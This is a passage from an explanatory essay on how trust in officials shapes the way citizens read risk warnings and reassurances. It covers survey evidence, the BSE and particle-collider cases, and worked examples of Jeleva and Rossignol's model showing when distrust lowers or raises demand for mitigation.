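People who distrust a government may still rely on it in a disaster. In the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 51% thought public institutions would probably be ready to protect lives in a large emergency. Only 40% trusted their government, so at least 11% must have expected protection from the institutions of a government they did not trust. People were less confident on questions closer to catastrophic risk. Only 42% thought a government decision would probably draw on the best available evidence, and 34% were confident that their government balances the interests of current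 and future generations.

Confidence in scientists is higher. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, 77% of American adults in October 2025 were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest, down from 87% in April 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share is now 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Confidence in medical scientists fell by a similar amount, from 89% to 79% (Pew Research Center, 2026). But 29% of Americans now have "a great deal" of confidence in medical scientists, compared with 24% in 2016, so the decline looks larger when measured from 2020.

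Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, found that most people in most countries outside the United States trust scientists. They used answers from 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023.

Pew's question is about motives, so someone could answer that scientists mean well and still think their pandemic models are poor. None of these surveys asked people whether they believed a particular official estimate.

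### What a warning or a reassurance should change

How much a message should change a person's mind depends on how often the sender would give the same message if the truth were different. Suppose 20 of 1,000 towns face some danger, and nobody can tell which. Before hearing any message, a resident of any of these towns should put her risk at 2%.

An honest and competent agency warns 90% of the towns in danger (18 of 20) and mistakenly warns 5% of the safe ones (49 of 980). Of the 67 towns warned, 18 are in danger, so a resident who hears a warning should raise her estimate of her town's risk from 2% to about 27%.

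Now suppose the agency exaggerates and also warns half of the safe towns. Then 18 of its 508 warnings are correct, and a resident who knows this should raise her estimate only to 3.5%. She may be right to disregard the warning even though the agency is as good at detecting real dangers as before.

Reassurances work the same way. The honest agency tells 933 towns that they are safe and is wrong about two of them, so its reassurance lowers a resident's estimate to 0.2%. An agency that hides 90% of real dangers reassures 949 towns, including 18 of the 20 in danger, so its reassurance leaves a resident's estimate almost unchanged, at 1.9%.

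| Agency | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if there is no danger | Belief after a warning | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 5% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Exaggerates | 90% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Hides dangers | 10% | 5% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Hides dangers and hates to cause alarm | 10% | 0.5% | 29% | 1.8% |

A citizen who thinks an agency exaggerates risks should mostly ignore its warnings but can still take comfort in its reassurances. If she thinks it hides dangers to avoid causing alarm, she should ignore its reassurances, but its rare warnings should worry her more than an honest agency's would. The same amount of distrust can therefore make her more or less worried, depending on which bias she suspects and what the agency announces.

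If she completely distrusts officials, she should keep her original estimate of 2%. Believing the opposite of what they tell her would make sense only if they were more likely to issue a warning when there was no danger than when there was, and even a thoroughly dishonest agency is unlikely to do that.

Citizens don't know how often an agency exaggerates or conceals risks. They can learn something from its record on floods or food safety, and from whether it gains or loses by raising the alarm. But an agency has almost no record on catastrophes, so two reasonable people may guess these rates very differently and draw different conclusions from the same announcement.

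### Trust can go with more worry or less

If people reason this way, those who trust officials should worry less about a hazard when officials are reassuring and more when officials are alarmed. Surveys show both patterns.

For *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (2015), Capon, Gillespie and colleagues interviewed 1,355 Australians by telephone in 2013 about nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles in products such as sunscreen. About 66% agreed that these particles were a risk to their health, compared with 27% of academics working in the field. The odds of agreeing were about a quarter as high among people with high trust in scientists as among people with low trust. For example, if 80% of the low-trust group agreed, about 52% of the high-trust group would agree.

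Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship in *The influence of disaster knowledge, official trust, and sources of warning information*. They surveyed 517 residents of the Chinese island of Hainan in the months after Super Typhoon Yagi struck in September 2024. People with more trust in the government's handling of typhoons, and in its experts and forecasters, saw more risk. The correlation was 0.39, so differences in trust account for about 15% of the differences in perceived risk.

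Different messages may explain the contrast. Officials on a typhoon coast issue warnings, so people who believe them have reason to worry. Nanotechnology specialists were much less worried than the public, so people who shared their view had less reason to worry. But neither survey varied the message, and the two also differed in country, hazard and questions.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Trust may shape how people see a risk, but fear may also lead people to trust whoever is protecting them. Wei and colleagues suggest that this happened in Hainan, where nearly all respondents had lived through a disaster and many were probably satisfied with the official response. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on every scale, which alone would create a positive correlation. The respondents were online volunteers, 78% of whom had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification.

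The Australian survey has a different problem. Capon and colleagues asked people how much they trusted scientists "to keep you safe" from any health effects of the particles, which is nearly the same as asking how risky they thought the particles were.

This wording points to a second way that trust can lower perceived risk. A citizen may believe a flood warning and still feel safe because she trusts the engineers who built the flood wall. *Public perceptions about climate change mitigation in British Columbia's forest sector* (Peterson St-Laurent, Hagerman and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research on climate change in which trust in experts can increase concern, because people see that the experts are worried, or reduce it, because people expect the experts to find a solution. Trust in protection may also explain why some earlier studies of natural hazards cited by Wei and colleagues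 found that people who trusted their government perceived less risk.

The two effects can occur together. Evensen, Warren and Bouder (2023), in *Satisfaction With Governmental Risk Communication Both Increases and Decreases COVID-19 Mitigation Behaviours*, surveyed 4,206 people in five European countries in spring 2021. Among people with similar views of the risks, those who thought their government communicated well about them took more precautions overall. But satisfaction was also associated with fewer precautions through its link to how people saw the dangers to society.

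A researcher could separate these explanations by measuring how much each person trusts an agency, then randomly assigning people to receive either a warning or a reassurance from it. If people reason as in the example of the towns, those who trust the agency most should raise their risk estimates most after a warning and lower them most after a reassurance. The researcher would also need to ask separately how likely people think the hazard is and how well they think the authorities would deal with it, to distinguish belief in the message from trust that the authorities will protect them.

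### False alarms

The exaggerating agency in the example loses credibility by warning too often. But a good agency should also give many false alarms if missing a real danger does much more harm than a needless warning. Suppose that evacuating a town costs 1 million and would prevent losses of 100 million if disaster struck. Evacuating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If officials evacuate every time the chance is 2%, each decision is sensible, even though about 49 out of 50 evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary.

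Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on the same point. An emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go free, because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse.

False alarms may still make people less willing to respond. Most American tornado warnings are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in unmeasured ways.

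Hurricane research gives less cause for concern. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the coast of the Carolinas in 1996. Officials had ordered evacuations for Hurricane Bertha in places it then largely spared, and Hurricane Fran arrived two months later. They found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated for Fran. Residents could follow Bertha's path on television and see why officials had been worried, much as the public could with asteroid 2024 YR4.

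People hear few warnings of global catastrophe, so unlike people in tornado-prone areas, they have little chance to learn from false alarms. They may also mistake successful prevention for a false alarm, for example when a government stops an outbreak from becoming a pandemic by closing airports.

### A reassurance that failed

The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", is probably the best-known case of the opposite error. Vets identified the disease in British cattle in 1986. In 1989, a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised the government that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement were wrong. Ministers repeated the first part far more often than the second. In 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front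 of the press to show that beef was safe.

In March 1996, the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in ten young people. The disease, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote and had played it down because they feared an overreaction. The inquiry found that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and had less confidence afterwards in what the government said about risk.

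The government kept reassuring the public about BSE because it understood that people were afraid. Capon and colleagues mention BSE as a case in which policy-makers failed to understand or align with public opinion, which seems too generous to the policy-makers. If officials will reassure the public whether or not they have good evidence of safety, people learn very little from their reassurance. A citizen who noticed this in 1990 would have been right to give the government's reassurances little weight, even though nobody was lying to her.

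She would have been wrong to assume the worst. In 2000, epidemiologists estimated that variant CJD would eventually kill between 70 and 136,000 people in Britain, and the death toll so far is near the bottom of that range.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Honest and competent experts can still make mistakes, and this matters most when the risk they announce is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that the report gives the chance of catastrophe *if its reasoning is sound*. The reader must also consider what happens if it isn't:

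chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × probability that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × probability that it is flawed)

Suppose the reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens is about one in a billion, which adds almost nothing. Her estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's.

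A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists also make errors when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

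The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders, which smash atomic particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could in theory convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

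In one of the safety studies, Dar and colleagues estimated the yearly risk at below 2 in a billion, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had not survived. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

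That outcome depends heavily on the weakest part of the argument, the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what number to use. If the reader in the example puts this chance at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, her final estimate is only 2 in a billion, about double the report's. A flaw in the proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and the strangelet disaster needed several unsupported hypotheses to be true at once. Still, anyone who relies on the lower number has to justify it too.

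The argument does justify scepticism about extremely small official numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure as an overall estimate of risk. Mangano's study with Steven Giddings of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used a better method, giving three separate arguments for safety, each of which would still offer some assurance if the ones before it failed.

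### Kent's criticism of the collider assessments

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the RHIC studies on different grounds. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asked whether the risks would be acceptable even if the calculations were right. Dar and colleagues had calculated a limit that comes to a 2 in 100 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth over the collider's planned ten-year life, and they called it a "safe and stringent upper bound". With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of that size amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people.

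Dar and colleagues also wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and if each carried a 2 in 100 million risk of destroying the Earth, the chance of destruction at some point would be about 63%. A team led by Wit Busza described risk limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this language, the team removed it and stated that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

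For comparison, Kent used the British rules for storing radioactive waste, which were meant to keep the risk of killing a few people below one in a million per year. Under the same standard, the risk of killing everyone on Earth would have to be below about one in a million billion per year.

These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. Busza's team also gave widely supported theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist, and stressed in its revised report that these reasons were convincing enough on their own. But in the original version, which reached the public, the team had suggested that the limits alone were reassuring enough. One can also object that Kent counted the possible deaths and left out the benefits of the research. Kent answers that benefits might justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and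 the public had heard that it was negligible.

So the public had some reason for distrust in this case, even if the physicists' physics was sound. They were judging what risk the rest of humanity should accept, which was outside their expertise, on behalf of institutions that wanted the experiment to go ahead. Kent adds that the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original report. In 2003, Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version. Kent proposes that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone plans a risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the result take part in the debate.

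### Why this is no excuse for ignoring warnings

The flawed-analysis argument applies to any estimate, since experts may be wrong when they call something dangerous as well as when they call it safe. Ord and colleagues accept this but point out that the possibility of error matters much more for very small estimates than for moderate ones. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any mistake means that the true figure is higher, because there is hardly any room below it. In their example, the same small correction might double a risk of 0.001% but would only raise a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

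A citizen might hear that some catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the analysis is worthless, and that there is no danger if it is, she should still put the risk at 5%. To put it at one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure that the analysis is worthless. That would take a great deal of evidence, not just a general dislike of experts.

Price reaches a similar conclusion by considering the consequences of error. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, so those who want to dismiss a warning carry the heavier burden of proof. Price wrote this in reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed concerns about existential risk from AI, but the principle applies to any hazard. It is a reason to take a warning seriously, but it does not determine how much money to spend in response.

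Taken too far, the principle would let anyone demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Price replies that a warning deserves attention only if people with relevant expertise support it. Ord and colleagues add that there should be some plausible way for the disaster to happen. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no more reason to think dropping it will than to think holding on to it will.

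## A model in which distrust lowers demand for mitigation

A citizen who gives an official estimate only half weight must base the rest of her judgement on something else. In Viscusi's formula, she uses her own earlier estimate. *Political decision of risk reduction* (Jeleva and Rossignol, 2009) instead assumes that, if she has no other probability she trusts, she considers the best and worst possible outcomes. In this model, doing so makes her want less mitigation from the government, even if the worst case terrifies her.

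Jeleva and Rossignol built their model in response to surveys of Europeans. In 2004, only 11% of respondents trusted their national government to inform them about environmental problems. The share who trusted what their government told them about radioactive waste fell from 29% in 2001 to 19% in 2005. The model allows for two sources of distrust. Experts may disagree about a new risk, so that the official figure is only an average of conflicting estimates, or citizens may distrust their government whatever the subject.

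### How the citizen judges a risk

Suppose the government announces that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause an average loss *V* if it happened. The expected loss is then *pV*. The worst possible loss is *b*, and the best case is no loss. Jeleva and Rossignol measure losses in units of satisfaction rather than money, so a loss can include illness or grief.

The citizen gives the official expected loss a weight of 1 − δ, where δ is her distrust. She divides the remaining weight between the worst case, which gets ε, and the best case, which gets γ, so δ = ε + γ. Here ε measures her pessimism and γ her optimism. If her wealth is *y* and gives her satisfaction *u*(*y*), her overall welfare is

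*W* = *u*(*y*) − (1 − δ)*pV* − ε*b*

Optimism has no term of its own because the loss in the best case is zero. The citizen believes the government completely and cares only about the official expected loss when δ is 0, while the official figure has no effect on her when δ is 1.

Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007) proposed this way of describing beliefs in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*. They wanted the simplest extension of standard theory that allowed for both optimists and pessimists. The extra weights depend only on whether an outcome is impossible, possible or certain, so a pessimist gives the worst case the same extra weight whether its official probability is one in ten or one in a million.

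### How much mitigation she wants

Now suppose the government can reduce the risk by a fraction λ, where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means removing the danger entirely, according to the government. It can make the catastrophe less likely, cutting *p* to (1 − λ)*p*, or less harmful, cutting *V* to (1 − λ)*V*. The expected loss falls to (1 − λ)*pV* either way. The government pays for this with a tax that takes the same share *t* of everyone's wealth. The citizen's welfare becomes

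*W* = *u*(*y*(1 − *t*)) − ε*b* − (1 − λ)(1 − δ)*pV*

The fraction λ appears in the last term but not in ε*b*. Mitigation reduces the loss that the government has estimated, but not the worst case that the pessimist fears. Even if the government says it has eliminated the danger, she still thinks the worst could happen.

To find the level of mitigation she prefers, compare the benefit and the cost of a little more. Raising λ slightly reduces her perceived loss at a rate of (1 − δ)*pV*. It also raises her tax, and the satisfaction she loses is her share of the extra cost multiplied by the value she places on a little more money. If the programme costs society *T*(λ) in total and society's total wealth is *Y*, she wants λ to rise until the two are equal:

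(*y*/*Y*) × *T*′(λ) × *u*′(*y*(1 − *t*)) = (1 − δ)*pV*

Here *T*′ is the cost of a little more mitigation and *u*′ is the satisfaction from a little more money. The left side grows with λ, because each further step of mitigation costs at least as much as the one before and leaves the citizen with less money. The right side doesn't depend on λ, but it is smaller for a more distrustful citizen. For her, more mitigation therefore stops being worth the cost at a lower λ.

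For example, suppose each citizen has a wealth of 100, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, and mitigation costs 5λ² per person. The government announces a 10% chance of catastrophe (*p* = 0.1) and an average loss of *V* = 0.5. On the logarithmic scale, a loss of 0.5 feels as bad as losing about 39% of one's wealth. The condition becomes

10λ / (100 − 5λ²) = 0.05 × (1 − δ)

| Distrust (δ) | Preferred mitigation (λ) | Spending per person |
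|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 (no trust) | 0 | 0 |

Halving the citizen's trust roughly halves the mitigation she wants and cuts the spending she supports to about a quarter, because the cost rises with the square of λ.

Pessimism also lowers demand for mitigation, but only because it is part of distrust. If a citizen becomes more pessimistic and no less optimistic, δ rises and she wants less mitigation. If her pessimism replaces optimism, δ and the mitigation she wants stay the same. Suppose two citizens both have δ = 0.5, the official expected loss is 0.05, and the worst possible loss is *b* = 0.8, which feels like losing 55% of one's wealth. The pessimist gives the worst case a weight of 0.4, so her perceived loss is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.345. The optimist gives it a weight of 0.05, so her perceived loss is 0.065. Both want λ = 0.25, half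 of what a trusting citizen wants, even though the pessimist perceives almost seven times the official expected loss.

A higher official probability increases demand for mitigation, so it can offset distrust. If the government announced a 20% chance instead of 10%, citizens with δ = 0.5 would want the same mitigation as trusting citizens who had heard 10%. An official might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but citizens who found out would presumably trust the next figure less. Jeleva and Rossignol also suggest that differences in trust could explain why countries facing the same official risk adopt different levels of protection.

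### A ban that people believe in

The results change if the government can ban the source of the danger. Jeleva and Rossignol have in mind products and technologies such as chemicals or nuclear power. They assume that even a distrustful citizen believes a ban will work, because she can check that a product is no longer on sale much more easily than she can check how dangerous it is when the government allows it. A ban therefore removes both the official expected loss and the feared worst case. It also deprives people of the product, which costs each of them a share θ of their wealth:

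*W* = *u*(*y*(1 − θ))

If the ban costs 10% of wealth, it reduces each citizen's satisfaction by about 0.105, whatever she believes about the risk. The table compares this loss with her total loss, including tax, if the government does nothing or adopts the partial mitigation she likes best.

| Citizen | No action | Best partial mitigation | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (δ = 0) | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.105 |
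| Distrustful optimist (δ = 0.5, ε = 0.05) | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.105 |
| Distrustful pessimist (δ = 0.5, ε = 0.4) | 0.345 | 0.342 | 0.105 |

The trusting citizen and the distrustful optimist prefer partial mitigation, and the distrustful pessimist wants the ban. She would want it even if she were much less pessimistic, since with δ = 0.5 any weight above about 0.10 on the worst case is enough.

The pessimist's willingness to pay depends heavily on the kind of measure offered. She would give up as much as 29 of her 100 for the ban, but only about 2.5 for a programme that, according to the government, would eliminate the risk just as completely. A trusting citizen would pay about 4.9 for either. A researcher would therefore conclude that distrust halves willingness to pay if the survey asked about the programme, but that it raises it sixfold if the survey asked about the ban.

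The same pessimism can therefore reduce support for partial mitigation and increase support for a ban. If a citizen shifts a little weight from the official estimate to the worst case, the partial programme becomes less valuable to her. A ban becomes more valuable, because its value now depends more on preventing the worst-case loss, which is larger than the official expected loss.

This exception covers only hazards that a government can ban or shut down, such as a pesticide or a reactor, and not natural ones such as earthquakes or asteroids. People may also doubt that a ban will work if the product is easy to smuggle or if other countries keep using the technology. If the danger crosses borders, they may find a national ban no more credible than any other official promise.

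### What parties offer voters

Jeleva and Rossignol then ask what level of mitigation an election would produce. In their model, two parties each announce a level of λ and try to win as many votes as possible. They use this model rather than a simple majority vote partly because a majority would ignore any risk that threatens only a small minority. Voters care about mitigation but also have other reasons to prefer one party, so a small change in λ might sway a voter who is almost undecided but not one who strongly favours a party for those other reasons.

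Each party gains the most votes by pleasing groups that are large and contain many nearly undecided voters. Both parties face the same problem and end up announcing the same policy, the one that maximises a weighted sum of the groups' welfare:

Σ *n*ᵢ × αᵢ × *W*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of people in group *i*, and αᵢ measures how readily they switch parties, so swing voters have more influence than loyal ones. If everyone faces the same risk and the government can choose any level of λ, the result lies between the levels that the groups want.

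With logarithmic satisfaction, the parties choose the level of mitigation preferred by someone with average distrust, where the average gives more weight to voters who switch parties more readily. Suppose half the population trusts the government completely and the other half has δ = 0.8. If both halves switch equally readily, the weighted average is 0.4, and the parties offer λ = 0.30 and spend 0.45 per person. If the distrustful half switches three times as readily, the weighted average rises to 0.6, λ falls to 0.20 and spending falls by more than half, to 0.20 per person, even though no voter's opinion has changed.

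Jeleva and Rossignol think it natural to assume that people who distrust the government are also more likely to switch parties. They show that, if everyone has the same income, a stronger link between distrust and switching leads to less mitigation. But they offer no evidence for the link, and distrustful people could instead be less likely to switch. They may stay home on election day or always vote for the same protest party, which would give the main parties little reason to court them.

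If everyone becomes richer in the same proportion, society chooses more mitigation. With logarithmic utility, the distribution of wealth does not affect the amount chosen. If money matters more to the poor than logarithmic utility implies, poorer citizens want much less mitigation than richer ones, and the parties offer less than a person of average wealth and distrust would want.

### How a ban can win when no group prefers it

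Voters may also differ in how much danger they face. Jeleva and Rossignol give the example of a chemical that is much riskier for the workers who make it than for the public. The workers know the subject and trust the official estimate, while the public distrusts it. In this version of the model, the parties choose among no action, one fixed level of mitigation and a ban.

Suppose the workers face a 35% chance of an average loss of 0.5 and trust that figure completely. The public faces a 1% chance of the same loss, but has δ = 0.5 and gives the worst case a weight of 0.125. Partial mitigation halves the official risk and costs 1.25 per person. The worst possible loss is still 0.8, and a ban still costs 10% of wealth. The two groups have equal political weight. The table shows the loss of satisfaction under each policy.

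| Group | No action | Partial mitigation | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Public | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Average | 0.139 | 0.107 | 0.105 |

The workers prefer partial mitigation and the public prefers doing nothing, but both parties propose the ban because it has the lowest average loss. It is a close second choice for both groups. The workers strongly oppose doing nothing, which would leave them unprotected, and the public objects to paying for partial mitigation, which would not address its worst fear. If the public fully trusted the government, partial mitigation would win easily, with an average loss of 0.058.

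Jeleva and Rossignol see this as a way for an extreme version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protective measures, to emerge from an ordinary election. This is possible, but in the example it requires the weight the public gives the worst case to fall within a narrow range. Below about 0.121, partial mitigation would win, and above about 0.129, the public would itself prefer the ban. The model can also produce a more familiar compromise, in which the government adopts partial mitigation even though every group would prefer either a ban or no action.

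### The case for "distrust leads to passivity"

From the model without a ban, Jeleva and Rossignol conclude that "distrust here leads to passivity". Their argument has five steps:

1. A citizen who distrusts an official estimate takes weight away from it and gives that weight to the best and worst outcomes.
2. Partial mitigation lowers the official expected loss but does not change the best or worst outcome.
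3. The citizen knows what mitigation will cost her.
4. Distrust therefore reduces the benefit she sees in mitigation but not the cost, and she wants less of it.
5. Parties that compete for votes offer less mitigation when voters want less.

The fourth step follows from the first three. The third step is a simplification, because the cost of a programme is usually an official estimate too. But relaxing it would probably strengthen the conclusion. A citizen who distrusts the government may well expect the programme to go over budget or some of the money to disappear, and either belief would make her want less mitigation.

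The fifth step holds if parties care only about winning. Jeleva and Rossignol suggest studying what happens when parties have policy preferences of their own. Unelected agencies or courts also make many decisions about mitigation, and few voters choose a party because of its plans for pandemics. Public distrust could therefore have little effect on policy, even if the model describes each citizen accurately.

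The second premise is the weakest. It is easiest to defend for measures that make a catastrophe less likely, such as safety checks at a laboratory. A leak is still possible after the checks and could be just as bad as before, so the checks will not reassure someone who worries about the worst case simply because it is possible.

The premise is much harder to accept for measures that limit the damage. In the model, these measures reduce the average loss *V* but leave the worst loss *b* unchanged. Yet if a chemical plant stores half as much poison, its worst possible accident is probably less deadly. Building shelters in a town or stockpiling a vaccine would probably also reduce the worst loss.

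A small change to the formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose that mitigation also reduces the worst loss, from *b* to (1 − κλ)*b*. When κ is 0, this is the original model, and when κ is 1, the worst loss falls in the same proportion as the expected loss. The benefit of a little more mitigation is now

(1 − δ)*pV* + κε*b*

With κ = 1, distrust now raises demand for mitigation for both the optimist and the pessimist in the earlier example. The trusting citizen wants λ = 0.49, at a cost of 1.22 per person. The distrustful optimist wants λ = 0.64, at a cost of 2.03, and the distrustful pessimist wants the maximum, λ = 1, at a cost of 5.

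The pessimist wants more mitigation than the trusting citizen whenever κ is above about 0.08, which means she believes a complete programme would reduce the worst loss by more than about 8%. For the optimist, who hardly thinks about the worst case, κ has to be above about 0.63.

Another defence of the second premise assumes that a citizen who doubts the government's estimate of the danger also doubts what it says about the remedy, so she doesn't believe that a programme would make the worst accident less severe. This is plausible if she distrusts the government about everything, but less plausible if she doubts the estimate only because experts disagree about a new hazard, since she may have no doubts about shelters or vaccines. Jeleva and Rossignol offer both general distrust of the government and expert disagreement as reasons for distrust, but their conclusion fits the first much better.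 They leave the case of a citizen who doubts only the remedy for later work.

This also affects their advice that governments should first restore trust to make mitigation politically acceptable, perhaps by giving independent agencies responsibility for research and risk information. An independent agency may convince people that an estimate is honest, but people who think the programme won't work will need evidence about the programme.

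### Citizens who replace the official figure with a higher one

The first premise is also open to doubt, because many people who reject an official probability have another one in mind. Suppose a citizen suspects that the government is hiding the true danger and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30%, not the official 10%. If she gives each figure half the weight, she arrives at 20%. In the original example, she would then want λ = 0.95 and spending of 4.55 per person, almost four times the spending a trusting citizen would want. If her own estimate were 0%, she would arrive at 5% and want only λ = 0.25, as in Jeleva and Rossignol's model.

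All three citizens give the official figure half its full weight, so each has δ = 0.5. Their demands differ because they put the other half on different possibilities. Like the citizen who suspects 30%, Jeleva and Rossignol's pessimist sees more danger than the government does, but she puts the other half on an outcome that mitigation cannot change.

The more accurate description probably depends on the hazard. When people have heard rival estimates, for example from an environmental group, they can easily replace the official number with another. For a completely new technology, people may have no number and think only about how badly things could go.

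### Ambiguity aversion

Economists have also studied people who doubt a probability without suspecting anyone of lying. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of not knowing the odds. Most people would rather bet on a known 50% chance of winning a prize than on a chance that is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) uses a model in which such a person considers several possible probabilities and gives extra weight to those that would be worst for her, so she behaves like someone with more pessimistic beliefs. If she thinks the chance of a disaster is either 5% or 15% and gives the higher figure a weight of 70%, she acts as though the chance were 12%, although the plain average is 10%.

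Alary and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion can increase demand for mitigation, contrary to the idea that distrust leads to passivity. It always raises willingness to pay to eliminate a risk completely, because doing so also removes the uncertainty about its probability. It also raises willingness to pay to limit the size of a loss, as long as the loss leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be.

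Measures that reduce the probability of a loss are more complicated, because their value can depend on whether they remove a fixed amount of risk or a share of it. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points, from 5% to 3% or from 15% to 13%. Another would cut it by a fifth, from 5% to 4% or from 15% to 12%. If the two starting figures get equal weight, both programmes remove an average of two points. But for the citizen who gives the higher figure a weight of 70%, the second programme removes an average of 2.4 points, because it removes three points if the higher figure is right.

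For the first kind of programme, Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion usually lowers demand. The programme removes the same amount of risk in every scenario, so her worries don't increase its benefit, but they do make her more reluctant to pay for it. If the disaster happens anyway, she will be poorer and will miss the money she spent, and she gives that possibility more weight than someone who doesn't mind ambiguity. For the second kind, Arthur Snow showed in 2011 that ambiguity aversion raises demand, at least when there is only one possible loss.

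Jeleva and Rossignol's programme is of the second kind, since it cuts the probability from *p* to (1 − λ)*p*. In the worked example, a citizen who acted as though the chance were 12% would want λ = 0.59 and spending of 1.74, compared with 0.49 and 1.22 for someone who accepted the official 10%. The two theories therefore predict opposite effects of doubting the official figure, even for the same hazard and programme. An ambiguity-averse citizen wants more mitigation because she shifts weight towards a higher probability, which the programme can reduce. In Jeleva and Rossignol's model, she wants less because she shifts weight to a worst case that stays possible whatever the programme does.

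The reason Alary and colleagues give for spending less may not apply when people pay for prevention long before a possible loss. *The impact of ambiguity and prudence on prevention decisions* (Berger, 2016) models this case. The money comes out of today's wealth, which the future disaster won't reduce. Berger finds that ambiguity aversion then generally raises spending on prevention, provided that prevention doesn't make the odds more uncertain and that people mind ambiguity less when they are better off. This model fits most catastrophe prevention better than one in which people pay and suffer the loss at the same time, because governments raise taxes for flood walls and vaccine research years before anybody needs them.

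Treich, who studies the *value of a statistical life*, expects the increase to be modest. This value is what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, added up until the reductions amount to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay 50 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value is 5 million. Ambiguity aversion raises this value if people have more use for money alive than dead, but Treich doubts that the effect can justify how much governments seem to spend on environmental risks with uncertain probabilities. *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity* finds that a person who dislikes ambiguity will not necessarily pay more when the odds become less certain, since the result also depends on finer details of her attitude to ambiguity.

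In one set of surveys, people who were uncertain about a hazard were willing to pay nearly as much to eliminate it as people who believed in it. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked Americans about BPA, a chemical in some plastic water bottles. Those who thought BPA affected them would pay an average of $205 a year to eliminate the risk, those who weren't sure would pay $174, and those who thought it didn't would pay $60. The question was about removing the risk completely, where ambiguity aversion should have its clearest effect. Being unsure about one's own exposure also differs from distrusting an official estimate.

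### When the doubt is about the remedy

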